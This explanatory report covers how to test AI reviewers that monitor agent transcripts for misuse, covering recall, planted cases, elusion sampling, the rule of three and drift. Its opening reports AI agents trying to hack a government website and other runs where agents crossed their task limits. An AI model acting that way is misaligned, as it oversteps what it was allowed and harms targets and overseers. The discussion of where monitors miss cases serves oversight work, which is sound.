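Outsiders sometimes find misuse before the AI company does. On 28 September, Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It said the attempts were consistent with other activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. An outside group can see what happened to a target without the agent's transcript, but it may not be able to tell whose agent was responsible.

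Even detailed reports are hard to compare. AISI's ten affected runs out of 122 came from difficult hacking tests with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, so 8% is not a failure rate for commercial AI models. Anthropic's seven known runs came from a much larger and more varied collection of 481 million records. Most of those records may have offered no opportunity for a similar attack, so dividing Anthropic's incidents by the total could make them look misleadingly rare.

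Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that there is also no common international record of such failures. It proposes that every report describe the task, the limit the agent crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what harm followed. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance that defines "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or oversight without anyone telling them to. A common definition would make reports easier to compare, but it would not reveal incidents that nobody had found.

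Outside access can help with that. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and lets METR interview employees who can share confidential information. Anthropic has also released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so other researchers can check its interpretation. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

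Access alone would not let METR measure what Anthropic's search missed. The seven known runs are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 transcripts from the 481 million would have about a one-in-7,000 chance of including any of them. An investigator who read the whole sample and found no attacks would still learn almost nothing about what share of such rare attacks the reviewer catches.

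## How can a reviewer be tested before and while it is relied on?

Checking a reviewer's flags measures its precision but not how many cases it missed. If people confirm 40 of its 100 flags, it caught 40 real cases. Its recall is then 80% if it missed ten others and about 4% if it missed 1,000.

To measure what a reviewer misses, an organisation needs cases of misuse or error that someone found or created without relying on the reviewer. It can test the reviewer on known cases, plant cases among live records, or have people read a random sample of unflagged records. Each method has a different weakness, so combining them makes sense.

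### Known cases

The simplest test is to run the reviewer on records that people have already labelled. Developers can do this before anyone relies on the reviewer and repeat it after every change.

The weakness is that people know about these cases only because somebody noticed them. Like the cases that OpenAI's employees reported, they may be more obvious than the rest, and they can't include kinds of misuse that nobody has discovered.

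The set also needs innocent records, so that the test measures false flags. Dubois and colleagues recommend covering every category in the rubric and including records that score near the threshold. Where real examples are scarce, they suggest adding synthetic ones and cite RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing AI judges. A set built this way has a different mix of cases from real records, so recall for each category is more useful than overall recall.

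### Planted cases

A tester can also slip invented misuse into the live records and see whether anyone raises the alarm. This tests everything between the event and the alert, including the recording software, the threshold and the people who check the flags. For example, a planted request about biological weapons on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have revealed that the filters there were off, which testing the filters on their own would not have done.

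However, planted cases leave out any misuse that the tester didn't think of, and they may look artificial. If every planted session uses a made-up customer name or is unusually short, the reviewer may catch them by that feature, which real misuse wouldn't share. One precaution is to ask people to pick out the planted records from a mixed batch without looking for misuse. If they can, the test is probably too easy.

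Someone also has to keep a private list of the planted cases. Otherwise, staff could investigate a colleague for something a tester invented, or count planted cases as real misuse.

### The elusion test

People who read a random sample of unflagged records can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to plant. Lawyers use this method to check what their software left out when it searched for relevant documents, and they call it an elusion test. Elusion is the share of the rejected documents that are in fact relevant. For a reviewer looking for misuse, it is:

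elusion = missed cases / all unflagged records

Low elusion does not mean high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents and rejects 900,000. Of the rejected documents, 45,000 are relevant, so elusion is only 5%. But recall is 55%, because the software selected 55,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents.

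The difference is even larger when misuse is rare. If one record in 10,000 contains misuse, a reviewer that never flags anything has an elusion of 0.01% and a recall of zero.

Elusion tests are nevertheless popular for collections with few relevant documents, because estimating recall directly would take a very large sample, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of records contained misuse, people would have to read about 38,500 random records to find that many cases.

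Sellers of legal review tools have often obscured this. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that they grossly exaggerate how accurately samples can measure recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. If 0.01% of records contain misuse, that margin is 200 times the base rate.

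Even a large sample can leave a lot of uncertainty. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. People read 1,500 of the 491,500 rejected documents and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, but it could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater, because that range treats the total of 10,000 as exact when it also came from a sample. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.

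ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that sampling only the rejected documents can overestimate recall, because people also make mistakes on the documents they have reviewed. A person checking an AI reviewer's flags may likewise dismiss a real case, so the sample should include dismissed flags as well as unflagged records. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends sampling from all documents if users are unsure which test to choose, since this also estimates recall and precision.

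### The rule of three

If people read a sample and find no misuse, some may still remain in the records they didn't read. Suppose a share p of the unflagged records contain misuse. The chance that n random records contain none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if people find nothing in n records, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn surgeons about reading too much into a series of operations without complications. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

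If a reviewer catches all of 100 known cases, its recall (the share of real cases it catches) could still be as low as 97% for cases of that kind. If people read 1,000 random records from a million unflagged ones and find no misuse, up to 0.3% of the unflagged records could still contain misuse, or about 3,000 missed cases. If the reviewer had caught 90 real cases, its recall could then be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

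Ruling out ten or more misses among the million records would require reading about 260,000 of them and finding none. Reading unflagged records is therefore a good way to detect common failures, but it can't show that a reviewer catches nearly all of a very rare kind of misuse.

The rule also assumes that the readers recognise every case. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises from 3,000 misses to about 4,300. The trials must be independent, so 100 slight variations on five attacks give much less evidence than 100 different attacks. The rule applies only when there are no failures. If the readers found one case in the 1,000 records, the limit would be about 4,700 misses.

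Repeating a test until it finds no misuse makes the result unreliable. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe legal teams that sample the unread documents, resume the review if they find anything relevant, then sample again. Suppose 0.3% of unflagged records contain misuse and that rate stays the same between tests. One sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no misuse, but across ten separate samples, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%.

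A perfect score is also an unnecessarily hard test for a good reviewer. The first three columns below use figures from Lewis and colleagues. Each result is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 80%:

| Known cases | Cases the reviewer must catch | Recall in the test | Chance that a reviewer with 90% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 34% |
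| 50 | 45 | 90% | 62% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 97% |

With only 14 cases, a reviewer that comfortably exceeds the target will usually fail. A single wrong label could also decide the result.

### Reading more of the doubtful records

People can find more misses in the same reading time by concentrating on records that score just below the threshold, where misses are often more common. This is a form of stratified sampling, which means dividing records into groups and sampling each group separately. Pinterest uses a similar approach to measure rare violations.

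Suppose that 20,000 of a million unflagged records scored just below the threshold, and that people have time to read 2,000 records. They read 1,000 from each group:

| Score | Unflagged records | Records read | Cases found | Records each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 0 |

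Each case has to count for the number of records it represents. Otherwise, five cases in 2,000 records would give an estimate of 2,500 misses in a million, which is 25 times too high.

If there were 100 misses, all just below the threshold, a simple random sample of 2,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none of them. Finding five misses also gives the developers examples to learn from.

The disadvantage is that people read fewer of the low-scoring records. By the rule of three, that group could still contain about 2,900 misses, compared with about 1,500 if people had read a simple random sample and found no misses in that group. Well-concealed misuse may get a very low score, so an organisation worried about it shouldn't concentrate almost all its reading near the threshold.

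### Where an average hides a weakness

A reviewer can do well overall and still fail on a particular language, length of record or type of fault. Suppose it is tested on 200 known cases, 180 in English and 20 in other languages. If it catches 171 of the English cases and nine of the others, its overall recall (the share of cases it catches) is 90%, but its recall is 95% in English and 45% in the other languages.

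With only 20 cases, the true rate behind the measured 45% could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. A test therefore needs enough cases in each subgroup that matters, not just a large total. The false-positive rate also needs to be measured by subgroup, since the reviewer may wrongly flag legitimate security work or speakers with a particular accent more often.

Developers who compare many groups will find some apparent weaknesses by chance. They should check a surprising result on new cases before changing the reviewer to fix it.

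### Keeping the test honest

A test overstates accuracy if developers used the same cases to write or revise the rubric. After Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of an indirect refusal, they reran the reviewer on the labelled set that had prompted the change. Only new cases could independently test the revised rubric.

The researchers labelled a quarter of their data and say it was difficult to choose the size. A fixed share is a poor guide because the precision of the result depends mainly on how many real cases and innocent records the labelled set contains. A quarter of a small collection might include only three real cases, while 1% of a huge one might include hundreds.

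The labels also need testing, by having at least two people label some of the same records independently. If the labelers often disagree, a small difference between two reviewers' scores may mean little.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that people then recheck the records where they disagreed with the software, and log every label they change. This corrects some human mistakes, but it can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Because people recheck only the disagreements, every label they change increases their agreement with the software, while mistakes that both made go unnoticed. It would be fairer to publish the scores from before and after the recheck, and to recheck some records where they agreed too.

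### AISI's framework for assessing graders

When a reviewer and a person disagree, the reviewer may be consistently stricter, or it may be erratic. AISI researchers proposed a way to tell these apart in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Their framework uses generalised linear models, which treat a score as the result of several influences added together. In a simple version:

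underlying score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the AI system being graded

The model also estimates cut-off points that turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with probabilities. Researchers can add terms for response length, question difficulty, or any grader bias towards a particular AI system.

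The same method works for yes-or-no flags. Suppose people flag 5% of both short and long records, while an AI reviewer flags 6% of short ones and 15% of long ones. The reviewer is only slightly stricter than people on short records, but its odds of flagging a record are almost 2.8 times as high for long records as for short ones. A term that combines grader and length would detect this difference. An average across all records would hide it and make the reviewer look moderately strict on everything.

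In one of the paper's examples, the graders mostly agreed about which responses were better but differed in how strictly they used the scale. A standard measure of their agreement came out below zero, but agreement rose substantially when the researchers removed the effect of each grader's general strictness. Moving a threshold could fix much of the difference in strictness, whereas erratic scores would call for a better rubric or model.

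All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method can recover patterns that the researchers built in, but not how common those patterns are in real reviewers. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appears to describe the same framework, also relies on simulated examples. Like simpler measures of agreement, the framework can't reveal a mistake that the people and the AI share. But it is practical to use because the code is public and it can assess the grader with the same data as the main study. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute says that researchers need to check an AI grader's reliability on their specific task.

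### When the reviewer or the records change

A good test result can go out of date, because an organisation may switch to a new reviewer model or its supplier may update the existing one without notice. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive versions of AI judges on four sets of judgements. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was reliably better than the 1.7-billion one, but there was no reliable improvement at any further step up to 32 billion parameters, or between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. A newer or larger reviewer therefore needs its own test before it replaces the old one.

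Accuracy can also fall when the reviewer itself hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, the organisation's policies or the mix of cases. For example, if a company lets more staff run security tests, a reviewer that rarely saw such work before may produce many more false flags. Rewriting the prompt may fix these but cause new mistakes in other cases.

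*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in the reviewer. The organisation regularly sends the reviewer a fixed set of human-labelled records, called anchors. Because the set is fixed, a lasting shift in its scores must come from the reviewer. If the flag rate on live records rises while the anchor scores stay the same, the live records have probably changed.

But anchors can't show whether the live records contain more misuse or just more innocent activity that confuses the reviewer. They also wouldn't reveal the kind of drift that PromptOps describes, since an unchanged reviewer would keep giving the same answers on old records. People have to label recent records as well to detect that drift.

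Regular testing can cause false alarms. Suppose a company plants 20 cases a week and investigates whenever the reviewer catches 14 or fewer. If recall falls from 90% to 70%, the company has an 83% chance of noticing within two weeks. If recall stays at 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% in any week but 45% over a year. *Who Drifted* uses a statistical test designed to stay valid however often someone checks the results.

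None of this shows how quickly a reviewer loses accuracy in ordinary use. PromptOps studied drift that the researchers had induced, and Yang, Hou and Yang compared versions side by side. A fixed timetable for retesting is therefore hard to justify, but a reviewer should clearly be retested after events such as a change to its model, prompt or threshold, a new version of the agent it reviews, or the arrival of a new group of users.

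### What a published claim should state

"Our reviewer is 98% accurate" tells an outsider almost nothing. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know:

- which model, prompt and threshold the organisation used, and when it ran the test
- what counted as misuse, and which records the reviewer never received
- where the test cases came from, and whether anyone had used them to write the rubric
- how many real cases the reviewer caught and missed, and how many innocent records it flagged and cleared, with margins of error
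- the results for each important subgroup
- how many people labelled the records, what they could see, and how often they disagreed
- how common misuse is in real use, and what precision to expect at that rate
- how many times the organisation ran the test, and what has changed since.

Yang, Hou and Yang also ask for tests of known biases, an estimate of how much several judges' errors overlap, and a log of how the system reached its verdicts. Publishing some of this could help people evade the reviewer, so an organisation could keep the exact prompt and planted cases private and let an outside auditor check them.

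A useful claim can still be short. A company might report that its reviewer read 1,000,000 of last month's 1,020,000 agent sessions and flagged 10,089, of which people confirmed 90. It could add that the reviewer caught 93 of 100 new planted cases, all involving stolen customer data, and that two people who hadn't seen its verdicts read 1,000 random unflagged sessions and found no misuse.

This implies that precision was 0.9% and that recall for planted data theft was probably at least 87%. The unflagged sessions could still contain about 3,000 cases, and nobody has checked the 20,000 sessions that the reviewer never read.
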